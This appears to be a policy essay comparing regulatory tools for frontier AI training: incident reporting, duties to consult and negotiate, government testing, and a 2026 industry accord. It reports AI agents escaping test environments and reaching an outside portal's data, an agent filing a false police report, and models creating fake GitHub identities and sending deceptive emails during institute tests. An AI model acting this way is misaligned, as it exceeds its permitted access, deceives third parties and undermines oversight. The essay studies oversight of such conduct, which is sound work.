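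OpenAI therefore took between 10 and 40 days to report what it had learned. A 72-hour deadline would have passed before it reported, if the deadline ran from the day in August when OpenAI first knew of the access. SB 53's 15-day deadline would also have passed, unless OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August. However, SB 53 did not require a report, because an intrusion that exposes data without injuring anyone falls outside the same definition.

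The announcement about Hugging Face came much faster. One explanation is that Hugging Face had already discovered the attack and could have disclosed it, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. Another is that OpenAI was reviewing a large number of incidents by August and needed time to work out what happened. Two cases are too few to choose between them, but a fixed deadline would matter most when the developer knows about an intrusion and the victim does not.

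Even if SB 53 had covered this case, a filing would not have solved the whole problem, because the law sends incident reports to California's emergency office and not to the organisation whose system the agents entered. The people running the portal needed to know which data the agents had reached and which weakness they had used. OpenAI has said that it notified affected organisations. A legal duty to do so by a set date would have protected Australia better than a confidential report to California.

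### Lawsuits and investigations

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. It did not sue under SB 53's own penalty clause. No court has ruled on the two claims. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

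The case shows how a published promise can become a legal risk. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, then broke its own policies and ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI had been making such assurances long before SB 53, but a mandatory framework requires every large developer to make promises, including any that would prefer to make none. However, a developer that has watched this lawsuit may word its promises more carefully and promise less.

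The penalties are small. According to IBTimes UK, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by each misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and asks for an order requiring it to change its practices. That order could affect future training far more than the penalties.

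Four nonprofits had filed their own case four days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. Among other incidents, it lists a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police and an agent's access to paywalled Georgia vote-count data. The nonprofits cite news stories for both. Outsiders can therefore sue without mandatory filings, but they depend on journalists to find out what happened.

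Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that the Federal Trade Commission was also examining several AI laboratories and that 15 state attorneys general wanted information from OpenAI about the break-in. These inquiries followed an attack that was already public, so they are weak evidence for filing duties, though they strongly suggest that officials lacked information they wanted.

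### The box-ticking objection

Critics of filing duties fear that companies will treat them as paperwork. A developer could hire people to write a framework that satisfies the law while its engineers carry on as before. The documents might even do harm if they reassure the public or take staff away from testing models. California's allegations against OpenAI fit this worry, because written policies don't improve safety if the company ignores them.

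Before SB 53 had its first test, the advocacy group ARI made a version of the objection in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It argued that the law makes companies' promises binding but has no systematic way to verify that they keep them, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ten months later, Hugging Face, Reuters and the attorney general were bringing out information that the state's incident-reporting system had not produced.

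Defenders of management-based regulation can reply that it aims to change what managers do, and that the document is a by-product. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, give the example of Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry's trade association. It requires managers to assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, set up employee training and tell the surrounding community about the risks and plans, but it does not prescribe any technology or level of safety. An outsider can check whether the training took place and whether the neighbours know what to do, so the plan is harder to fake than a document that only the company uses.

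The pollution studies are a better reply because they measured results. Some plants may have just ticked boxes under the state planning laws, but on average, plants with a duty to plan cut their releases more than plants without one. The objection is therefore wrong about planning duties in general, though New York's hiring law shows that it can be right about a particular one. The pollution laws operated alongside a public register of releases, which let outsiders see whether conditions at a plant had changed. In New York, outsiders could not tell which employers had to publish an audit.

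SB 53 is closer to the New York case than to the pollution laws in this respect. It is fairly clear about which companies it covers, but it does not require them to report any number that would show whether their models are becoming safer. A quarterly count of losses of control during testing would be a start. With that count, California could have seen whether the number was rising and asked the company why before opening an investigation.

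The incident count could mislead for the same reason as the chemical release figures. A developer that improved its monitoring would find more incidents and look worse than a rival that had barely looked. Officials would also need to know how many test runs the developer had monitored and how, and to verify a sample of the records themselves. Without these checks, the easiest way for a company to improve its figures would be to monitor less.

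## The duty to consult before acting

Under a duty to consult, the company has to consider the regulator's answer to its filing before it acts. Suppose the example company tells a regulator on 1 July that it will start its 45-day pre-training run on 3 August and test the model for hacking skill afterwards. The regulator replies that foreign spies have been trying to break into similar data centres. It suggests an extra test halfway through the run, so that the company knows how much harm a thief could do with the unfinished model. The company may refuse, but it has to make that decision knowing about the spies and write down its reasons.

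Consultation is useful only if the company notifies officials while it can still easily change its plan. The company must also give them enough detail to form a view, because they can say little about a compute figure alone. Officials then need time to read the material and perhaps consult a specialist in another agency. The company must reply with reasons; otherwise it could ignore the advice without reading it. Finally, the process must leave a record that lets a court check whether the company took each step, without having to decide whether its reasons were good.

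An American law about historic places has all of these parts, and agencies have worked under it for 60 years.

### Section 106, step by step

Congress passed the National Historic Preservation Act in 1966, after highway building and urban renewal had destroyed old neighbourhoods across the country. Before a federal agency decides to carry out, fund or license a project, Section 106 of the Act requires it to take into account the project's effect on historic properties and give the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation (ACHP), an independent federal body, a chance to comment. *Historic Properties and Federal Responsibilities* (DeSantis, 2023) quotes the legal definition of consultation as "seeking, discussing, and considering" the views of others and seeking their agreement where feasible.

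Suppose a utility wants to run a power line across federal land. The agency that manages the land first decides whether such a project could affect historic properties. If it could, the agency draws a boundary around the area where effects might occur, which can include places that only have a view of the line. It then looks for historic properties inside the boundary with the help of the State Historic Preservation Officer, who represents the state. It must also consult any Native American tribe that attaches religious or cultural significance to a property.

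If the agency finds no historic properties, or finds some but expects no harm to them, it sends its evidence to the state officer, who has 30 days to object. If the officer doesn't respond in that time, the review ends. If the officer objects, the agency can keep talking with the officer or ask the ACHP for an opinion. The agency must consider that opinion but need not follow it.

If the agency expects harm, which the rules call an adverse effect, it discusses with the other parties how to avoid, reduce or compensate for it. The talks usually end in a signed agreement that binds the agency. If the talks fail, the agency can formally end them and ask the ACHP for comments, which are due within 45 days. ACHP regulations require the head of the agency to consider these comments personally. The agency must also write a summary of the decision that includes its rationale and evidence that the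 head considered the comments. The project may then go ahead, even if it will destroy the historic property.

In the meantime, the rules let the agency authorise planning that destroys nothing, as long as it does not rule out ways of dealing with the harm later. A utility could survey its route, for example, but not clear it.

### What the reviews find

Few Section 106 reviews find that a project would cause harm. According to ACHP (2025), about 120,000 projects are reviewed each year, and about 2,000 of them, or 1.7%, lead to a finding of adverse effect. Utah's preservation officer, Chris Merritt, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources in October 2025 that his team reviewed about 1,500 projects a year and found adverse effects in 3.2% of them, or about 48 (*The Section 106 Consultation Process Under the National Historic Preservation Act*, 2026). ACHP (2026) reports that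 participants settle more than 95% of reviews without the council's involvement.

Most of the harmful projects end in an agreement. DeSantis repeats the ACHP's phrase, the "vast majority", which could mean 80% or 99%.

A project with no historic property nearby does no harm whether or not anyone consults. A 2010 study cited by DeSantis found that about 85% of the cases reviewers checked for historic properties each year involved none. The ACHP therefore claims too much for the law when it presents its figures as a success because "roughly 98 percent" of projects are designed to avoid harm.

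Individual projects are better evidence that consultation can change a plan. Steven Concho, the preservation officer for the Pueblo of Acoma in New Mexico, told the hearing about a carbon dioxide pipeline planned to cross 14 miles of the tribe's land. The company paid for Acoma experts to survey the route with its archaeologists and engineers. In six weeks they found more than 150 cultural sites, 90 of which standard archaeological methods would have missed, and the company moved the pipeline to avoid all of them. Concho was arguing for the law and naturally chose a good example. In this case, consultation helped because the tribe knew things the company could not have found out alone and spoke up before the company had fixed the route.

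### The objection that consultation causes delay

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the United States to build more infrastructure, argues that Section 106 has grown from a modest check into a heavy burden. Its main example is SunZia, a power line of more than 500 miles from a New Mexico wind farm, for which federal permitting took about 15 years. To assess the line's visual effects, officials studied the area within five miles of it on each side, which IFP estimates at 5,200 square miles, more than twice the area of Delaware. When SunZia began delivering power in April 2026, a federal court in Arizona was still considering whether to cancel some of its authorisations, because tribes and nonprofit groups argued that the agency should have assessed an entire valley as a historic property.

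According to IFP, uncertainty costs developers more than surveys do. The state officer's 30-day period starts only once the agency has supplied adequate documents, and there is no deadline for drawing the boundary, looking for historic properties or negotiating an agreement. Developers who fear a lawsuit may accept terms that have little to do with history. One offshore wind company agreed to pay for a fitness lane near a boardwalk, and a power company had to fund podcasts. IFP accepts that few projects harm historic properties and that the government usually wins in court. But it points out that a disproportionate number of the harmful projects are large energy and infrastructure projects.

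Preservation bodies reply that federal agencies cause much of the delay. Members of the National Conference of State Historic Preservation Officers (NCSHPO, 2025) complain most often that agencies consult too late, send incomplete documents and rely on state offices to do work that agency staff should do. The state offices are also short of money and staff, although most still answer within 30 days. The ACHP Foundation (2026), a separate body that supports the council's work, observes that the regulations set strict deadlines for everyone who comments but none for the agency, and that the agency quite often holds up a case by failing to move it forward.

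Andy McDonald of Montana-Dakota Utilities told the Senate hearing how a small disagreement between two federal agencies delayed the rebuilding of three miles of power line across land they manage. One agency wanted to review only its own land, while the other wanted to review the whole line, including private land. McDonald put the delay at 12 to 18 months. He said the consultation itself had not taken that long, but the company had missed the building season, which lasts about two months at the mountainside site.

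The two sides are mostly describing different projects. Routine reviews are quick, while the long delays occur in large projects, at steps that have no deadline and that the agency largely controls. This is a concern for frontier AI, because a training run above 10^26 operations is much more like SunZia than like a fence repair. Such runs are few, expensive and contested, so regulators would have a reason to examine each one closely. A developer that has reserved its chips for certain months could also miss its slot, as the utility missed its summer.

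IFP's remedies would suit an AI law too. IFP proposes a deadline for every step. People who don't raise an objection while the agency can still act on it would lose the right to raise it in court. A court that finds a procedural mistake would normally tell the agency to correct it without cancelling the permit.

The ACHP is revising its rules. Its vice chairman, Travis Voyles, ordered a review in February 2026, according to NATHPO's *ACHP Review and Potential Revisions to the Section 106 Regulations*. By July, the ACHP had drafted a new provision on "default timelines and agency control" (ACHP 2026). The draft also appears to change the reason for starting early, from considering a broad range of alternatives to considering a broad range of mitigation. This matters because a builder can agree to mitigation, such as photographing a house before demolishing it, at almost any stage, but can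 realistically adopt an alternative, such as moving a road, only at the start.

A government can also shorten consultation without changing the law. President Trump declared an energy emergency in 2025, which let agencies use emergency procedures. The National Conference of State Historic Preservation Officers explains that state officers then get seven days instead of 30, and that the project can proceed even if they have asked for more information. According to conference slides from the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation, about 550 projects have been reviewed this way.

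### The National Environmental Policy Act

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, works on the same principle but covers far more subjects. A federal agency that plans a major action with significant environmental effects must publish a draft impact statement, take comments from the public and other agencies, and respond to them in the final version.

The Supreme Court explained the limits of this duty in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service wanted to allow a ski resort on national forest land in Washington State, where it might harm a herd of mule deer. The Court held that the service had to study the harm and discuss ways to reduce it, but did not need a finished plan to reduce it. The service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd, as long as it had studied the loss first.

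Lower courts could still demand ever more thorough studies. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The D.C. Circuit rejected the approval because the board had paid too little attention to the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It told judges to defer to agencies on how much detail a study needs, and held that the board did not have to study separate projects it had no authority over.

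These reviews can change projects substantially. IFP gives the example of Lava Ridge, a proposed wind farm in Idaho that would have been visible from a former internment camp for Japanese Americans. In the final impact statement, the agency chose a version with about 40% less generating capacity, whose nearest turbine would be nine miles from the camp. The state preservation officer ended the Section 106 talks anyway, and the agency needed several more months to obtain and answer the ACHP's comments. It approved the project in December 2024, and the incoming Trump administration cancelled it. IFP blames the delay for the cancellation, but concedes that the new administration might have cancelled the wind farm even after construction had begun.

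Such changes take time. The White House Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years. In 2023 Congress set limits of two years for an impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment, with extensions available. The Breakthrough Institute, another think tank that favours faster permitting, examined appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, but the cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency published its environmental decision. An opponent with a weak case can therefore still delay a project long enough for its investors to withdraw.

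### A training run usually needs no permit

Both laws bind a public agency making a decision. The utility needs a permit, so it waits while the agency consults. If the agency skips a step, opponents can sue, and a court can cancel the permit or order work to stop. In December 2010 a federal court halted the Imperial Valley Solar project because the agency had not adequately consulted the Quechan Tribe. The developer went bankrupt within two months, though IFP names falling solar panel prices and lost financing as major causes.

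A company that trains an AI model in its own data centre usually needs nobody's permission. DeSantis notes that Section 106 generally does not apply to private activity unless it involves federal money, a federal permit or some other federal link. The data centre might need a federal permit, to build across a wetland for instance, but the review would concern the wetland and any historic properties nearby. After *Seven County*, the agency would have good grounds to leave the models the company planned to train there out of its review.

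An AI law would therefore have to place the duty on the company. The company, which profits from going ahead, would write the reasoned reply itself. Judges would need a new test for the reply. They ask whether an agency's decision was arbitrary, but private companies do not normally have to justify their business decisions in that way. A narrower test would be whether the company answered each objection and had evidence for the facts it relied on.

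The law would also need something to replace the permit, because otherwise the company could start the run without answering the regulator's letter. One option is a fine, but it would have to be much larger than California's maximum of $1 million, which would pay for only about ten hours of the example run at $2 per chip-hour. The other is a waiting period with a fixed end, during which the company could not start the run.

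### Europe's structured dialogue

The EU AI Act leaves it to the regulator to start discussions. Suppose the AI Office reads the example company's model report and suspects that the tests were too easy. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the company to provide its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or there are signs of systemic risk. The AI Office can demand access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code.

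Before using either power, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company. Under Article 92, the dialogue covers the company's internal testing and safeguards. The company can explain its tests before it receives a formal demand, and officials can find out which documents to ask for. In a dialogue about corrective measures, a company may also offer commitments, and the Commission can make those commitments binding.

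The AI Office can choose whether to hold a dialogue, however, and a company cannot insist on one. The Act does not set a length for the dialogue, tie it to the start of a training run, or require the company to give a reasoned response to the Office's views. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. It does not have to announce a request or publish the reply, so a dialogue could begin and end without outsiders hearing of it.

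European officials are in a stronger position in these talks than the ACHP, because the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk. For models on the EU market, the consultation is therefore backed by a veto, which gives a company a commercial reason to take the Office's advice seriously. That reason is weaker for a model still in training, which the company can finish and sell elsewhere.

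### Executive Order 14409

The American counterpart is the voluntary review that President Trump established on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) are to devise classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director is to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still under development will qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners.

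This could be a serious consultation for a developer that takes part. Officials get the model itself, whereas California's emergency office gets only a summary, and the NSA may know of threats the company doesn't know about. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to see closer cooperation on security, but also to face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. It warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

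But the review comes too late to affect the decision to train the model. The order does not require the company to explain why it rejects advice.

The government was due to complete the rules for the review by 1 August. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House intends to keep them secret. De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. She objects that developers cannot tell which abilities bring a model under review, when the 30-day period starts or what happens when it ends. Around 100 organisations have early access to models, but the government has not published how it chose them. Within days of signing the order, the administration reportedly also told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its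 assessments.

De Mooy points out that export controls already combine secrecy with clear rules. The government publishes the computer speeds and encryption strengths above which a company needs a licence, but keeps its own assessment methods classified. She proposes something similar for AI, with a public threshold so that a developer knows before a training run ends whether the review will apply. The review would have a maximum length, after which the company could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why.

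There is a strong case for giving consultation a fixed end, because a voluntary process can become an approval requirement without anyone declaring it one. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 through a two-week restricted rollout, while the framework was still being prepared. De Mooy suspects that developers cooperate because they think resisting would be worse for them, and the government had suspended access to Anthropic's models for 19 days that summer. If a company believes it cannot safely release a model until officials are satisfied, those officials have a veto in practice, whatever the order says about licensing.

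| Part of a consultation | Section 106 | EU structured dialogue | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice | Before the agency approves the project | When the AI Office chooses | Before release, if the developer takes part |
| Enough information | Evidence for each finding | Whatever the Office asks for | Access to the model |
| Time to respond | 30 days, or 45 for final comments | No set period | Up to 30 days |
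| Reasoned reply | Required from the head of the agency if talks fail | Not required | Not required |
| Review by a court | Yes, of the agency's decision | Of the Commission's decisions, not the company's reply | No new right to review |

### Notice before training

The Commerce Department's quarterly notices and Belfield's risk assessments would both start discussions with the company before training. Neither proposal requires the company to give a reasoned reply, although legislators could easily add that requirement.

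A duty to consult before acting has to keep pace with AI development, where the main training run can be over in weeks. The table compares several consultation periods with the example run.

| Period | Length | Compared with a 45-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Section 106 review | 7 days | About a sixth |
| Restricted rollout of GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | 2 weeks | Just under a third |
| Ordinary Section 106 response, or the longest review under the June 2026 order | 30 days | Two-thirds |
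| ACHP's final comments when talks fail | 45 days | The same |
| Answer, correction and follow-up under the Commerce rule, each used once in full | 51 days | Slightly longer |
| Limit for an environmental impact statement | 2 years | About 16 times as long |

A review on the scale of an impact statement would take too long for a single training run, because the company would have several newer models by the time the review ended. A 30-day period is feasible if it comes before the run, but not if it starts when the run does, because two-thirds of the training would be finished before the regulator had to respond.

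The cost of the waiting period depends on whether the chips sit idle. At $2 per chip-hour, the example company's 50,000 chips cost $2.4 million a day, so an unexpected 30-day wait would waste $72 million. If the company knows about the waiting period in advance, it can give notice 30 days before the planned start and use the chips for other work until then. Most of the wait could therefore overlap with planning the company has to do anyway.

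A review before release is harder for a developer to accommodate. If it releases a new model every three months, a 30-day review takes up a third of that interval, during which the finished model earns nothing. The developer can use the time for its own final tests, but if the review is voluntary, a rival that skips it reaches customers first, whereas a compulsory review would at least apply to both.

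For the August run, the company could send its notice on 1 July. The notice would describe the planned compute, expected abilities, security, test schedule and use of older models to write training code. The regulator would have three working days to say whether any listed item was missing, and until 31 July to comment. In the meantime, the company could prepare data and run small experiments, much as the utility can survey its route. It would answer each comment in writing before starting on 3 August. It might agree to a test halfway through the run but refuse to have people check every line of AI-written code, because this would take six weeks. It could offer instead to have them check the code that controls security.

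An executive, like a busy agency head, could sign a stock reply to every comment. Section 106 guards against this by making the agency head personally responsible only in the rare cases where talks fail. An AI law could similarly require the chief executive's signature only where the company rejected advice about a serious danger. With one or two such runs a year, the burden would be small.

Plans also change during a run. If the company decided in September to add reinforcement learning, which would take the total above 10^26 operations, it could send a short supplementary notice and give the regulator seven days to respond. Training should continue meanwhile. If every change interrupted the run, officials would gain something close to a power to stop training, and the company would have a reason not to report changes.

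The regulator's comments in July would rest on forecasts. A second consultation in late September, after the first tests and before the company used the model internally, would probably change the company's plans more than the first, because restricting which systems the new model can reach takes much less work than redesigning a training run. By then the company could also move its chips to other work while it waited for an answer.

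## The duty to negotiate and what it can secure

Under a duty to consult, the example company can refuse in writing to follow the regulator's advice and then start its run. A duty to negotiate would also oblige it to try honestly to reach an agreement. Suppose the regulator asks the company to pause the run halfway for eight days of security tests, and the company offers to test a saved copy of the model while training continues. The two sides would have to meet, explain their positions and consider each other's proposals. An agreement would bind the company, much as an agreement under Section 106 binds a federal agency. If the talks failed, the company could follow its own plan.

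None of the frontier AI laws described so far imposes a duty to negotiate, although Europe's structured dialogue comes close when the AI Office chooses to hold one. American labour law and Canadian law on Indigenous rights have decades of cases on what such a duty requires.

### Good faith in American labour law

Section 8(d) of the National Labor Relations Act requires an employer and its workers' union to meet at reasonable times and bargain in good faith over pay, hours and other working conditions. It does not require either side to accept a proposal or make a concession. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act, has to infer good or bad faith from how each side behaves.

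A company's refusal to support its own claims is one sign of bad faith. In *NLRB v. Truitt Manufacturing* (1956), an employer told the union it could not afford a raise of ten cents an hour but would not show its accounts. The Supreme Court held that this refusal could be evidence of bad faith. Another sign is acting alone while talks continue. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), the employer changed sick leave and pay during negotiations, and the Court found a violation without requiring proof of a dishonest motive. An employer may impose its final offer only after the two sides reach a genuine deadlock, called an impasse.

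Under the same rules, if the example company claimed that an eight-day pause was too expensive, it would have to show its calculation, at least in confidence. It also could not start the run while talks were under way. But employers and unions can argue for months over whether they have reached an impasse, so an AI law would need a fixed date on which the duty to negotiate ends.

The remedies are weak. The Board can order an employer to resume bargaining, reverse an unlawful change and pay workers what they lost because of it, but it cannot impose contract terms. In *H. K. Porter Co. v. NLRB* (1970), the Board had found that a company refused to deduct union dues from wages purely to prevent an agreement, and had ordered it to grant the deduction. The Supreme Court held that the Board had no power to impose the term, even after years of bad-faith bargaining. The same year, in *Ex-Cell-O*,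 the Board decided that it could not award workers the pay they would probably have won through good-faith bargaining. An employer may therefore save more in wages by stalling than it spends on lawyers.

Kate Bronfenbrenner's *No Holds Barred* (2009) found that 52% of newly formed bargaining units had no contract a year after the workers voted for a union, and 37% still had none after two years. These figures do not isolate the effect of the duty to negotiate, because every employer in the study was under it and some of the delay came from honest disagreement. But they suggest that an order to keep negotiating would be of little use for a training run that lasts 45 days.

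Unions can also strike, and the Supreme Court has treated such economic pressure as part of the bargaining system. A regulator without a veto lacks this leverage because it cannot withdraw anything the company needs for its run.

### Haida Nation and the duty to accommodate

In 1999 British Columbia let the timber company Weyerhaeuser take over a licence to cut trees on Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off its coast. The Haida people had claimed the islands for more than a century but had not yet proved their title in court. In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the province had a duty to consult them anyway. The duty arises when a government knows that an Indigenous right may exist and is considering something that might harm it.

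How much the government must do depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. For a weak claim or minor harm, it may only have to give notice, share information and discuss any concerns. For a strong claim and serious harm, it may have to let the community take part formally in the decision and give written reasons. It may also have to accommodate the community by changing the plan to avoid irreparable harm or reduce the damage. The Court said the process gives the community no veto while its claim is unproven. Both sides may bargain hard, but the government may not treat the talks as a formality after it has already decided.

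This sliding scale would suit AI better than one fixed procedure. A developer repeating a familiar training run could just send a notice and answer questions, while one whose last model had escaped its test environment could have to negotiate for weeks and explain in writing why it refused each safeguard.

Canadian courts have a stronger remedy than the American labour board because they can cancel government approval of a project. In *Clyde River* (2017), the Supreme Court cancelled permission for seismic testing off Baffin Island. When the Inuit asked about the effects on marine mammals, the companies had answered with a 3,926-page document, mostly in English, which many residents could not download over their slow internet connections. An AI developer could similarly give a regulator more test logs than it could review.

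In 2018 the Federal Court of Appeal cancelled the approval of the Trans Mountain pipeline expansion because officials had mostly recorded Indigenous groups' concerns without responding to them. The ruling delayed the project and forced the government to hold new and better talks, but it did not give the groups a veto. The government approved the pipeline again in 2019, the court upheld that approval in 2020 over the continuing opposition of several First Nations, and the expanded pipeline opened in 2024.

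The terms that communities obtain vary widely. Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh, who has compared mining agreements in Australia and Canada, attributes much of the variation to the communities' bargaining power. The *Haida* duty to consult binds governments, so the company in that case, Weyerhaeuser, did not owe it. A company training an AI model also usually has no permit for a court to cancel, so an AI law would have to create bargaining power in some other way.

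### A simple bargaining model

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a safeguard costs the developer c, that refusing it creates an extra chance q of a later loss, and that the loss would be L. A developer that cares only about money accepts the safeguard if

c < q × L

At $2.4 million a day for chips, the eight-day pause costs about $20 million. If the later loss would be $500 million, the company accepts only if q is more than 4%, since 4% of $500 million is $20 million. If q were 3%, the company would refuse, because refusing would cost it $15 million on average, which is less than the cost of the pause.

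Negotiation can also work by reducing c. Testing a saved copy while training continues might cost $2 million, and the company would accept that at any q above 0.4%. The regulator would get most of the information it wanted at a tenth of the cost. This is the best argument for talks over an exchange of letters, because the two sides may not find the cheaper option until they discuss what the test is for.

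When the regulator has no veto, q has to come from other sources:

| Possible result of refusing | Extra chance | Loss | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court finds the company liable for an accident | 2% | $500 million | $10 million |
| The government ends a contract | 5% | $100 million | $5 million |
| Customers leave after bad publicity | 1% | $300 million | $3 million |
| Another agency suspends sales of the model | 0.5% | $600 million | $3 million |

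Together these come to $21 million, so the company would narrowly accept the pause. It would refuse if it had no government contract.

Publicity puts pressure on a company only if someone outside the talks learns of the refusal. Liability also depends on the record, because a written warning helps an injured person prove that the company knew of the danger. The threat from other agencies was real in the summer of 2026, when, as De Mooy recounts, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. A regulator that could reliably get another agency to issue such an order would have something close to a veto, even if its own statute gave it none.

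When q = 0, the right-hand side of the formula is zero, so the company accepts only safeguards that cost it nothing or save it money. It may sign a long agreement, but the agreement will contain only things the company already did or wanted to do. Even when q is well above zero, L counts only the company's own losses. An accident that did $10 billion of damage to strangers would add only $500 million to L if that was all the courts could make the company pay.

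### Binding commitments under the EU AI Act

The EU has the clearest mechanism for making negotiated commitments legally binding. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, if a provider in a structured dialogue offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Suppose the AI Office finds that the example company's released model helps hackers too readily. The Office could order the company to fix the problem or, at worst, withdraw the model from the European market. The company offers to limit the riskiest functions to verified users and to pay for outside tests every quarter. In return, the Office closes the case, and the company avoids an order that officials would have written alone. The Office's power to order a withdrawal raises q in the formal model, so the company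 has a reason to offer safeguards it would otherwise refuse.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this mechanism with EU competition law, under which companies have long offered commitments to end an investigation. The Commission can fine companies that break these commitments. In 2013 it fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to show millions of Windows users the choice of web browsers it had promised in 2009.

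The AI Act is less explicit. Its article on fines covers a provider that ignores a measure the Commission has requested, but does not list breaking a commitment as a separate offence. The Commission could argue that breaking a binding decision infringes the Act. It could also reopen the case, formally request the same measure and fine the company if it refused again. This would take longer.

The only enforcement reported so far is requests for information, which come at an earlier stage than commitments. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In some, the Office asked developers about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent others to more than 30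 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and, according to Mondaq, had not taken part in informal compliance talks with the Office. Staying out of those talks therefore had a mild consequence, which other companies may notice.

### Testing agreements with government institutes

In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

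Neither CAISI nor its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has statutory power to demand a model. If a developer stops cooperating, either body can complain or withdraw its help, such as expert advice on a weakness it has found. Developers have some reason to keep cooperating, since they get skilled testers and can tell customers that a government examined the model. De Mooy suggests that the wish to advertise a completed review could be the main incentive under the voluntary American framework of 2026.

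Such a promise can take effect slowly, as it did in Britain. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that several of them had not given the British institute pre-release access. Cooperation later improved, and by the end of that year the British and American institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

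Access of this kind produces evidence that a filing would not. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the British institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safety filters, so the count does not measure how often the released products would behave this way. These conditions also meant that a government test caused some of the problems it was meant to study. The institute is now building closer monitoring.

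The new American framework may go further than the 2024 agreements by briefly restricting internal deployment, which California's law leaves to the company. According to Nolan, developers would hold a submitted model in a high-security environment during a review of up to 30 days, log all access to it and limit their own employees' use. However, officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, by which time the company may have been using them internally for months.

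These arrangements can also change with the government. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* describes critics who accuse the Trump administration of denouncing Biden-era safety work and then haphazardly recreating parts of it. A company that gives an institute access under one set of officials cannot be sure what their successors will do with the results. CAISI has reportedly been ordered to stop publishing, so the public cannot count on seeing the results.

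### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has the formal title Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is one page long and describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
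- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The first layer covers training, which most of the filing duties miss. But as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains, the document does not define independence, set a method for the audits or require companies to publish the results. It also leaves open what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

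In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies, objects to the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody can prove such a statement false. By law, a CFIUS agreement to reduce a security risk must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The comparison is useful for drafting, but CFIUS is less useful as a model for talks without a veto, because a company negotiates with it knowing that the president can block the deal.

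The wording is also a little firmer than this criticism suggests. The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* ends with a statement that the companies "are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it.

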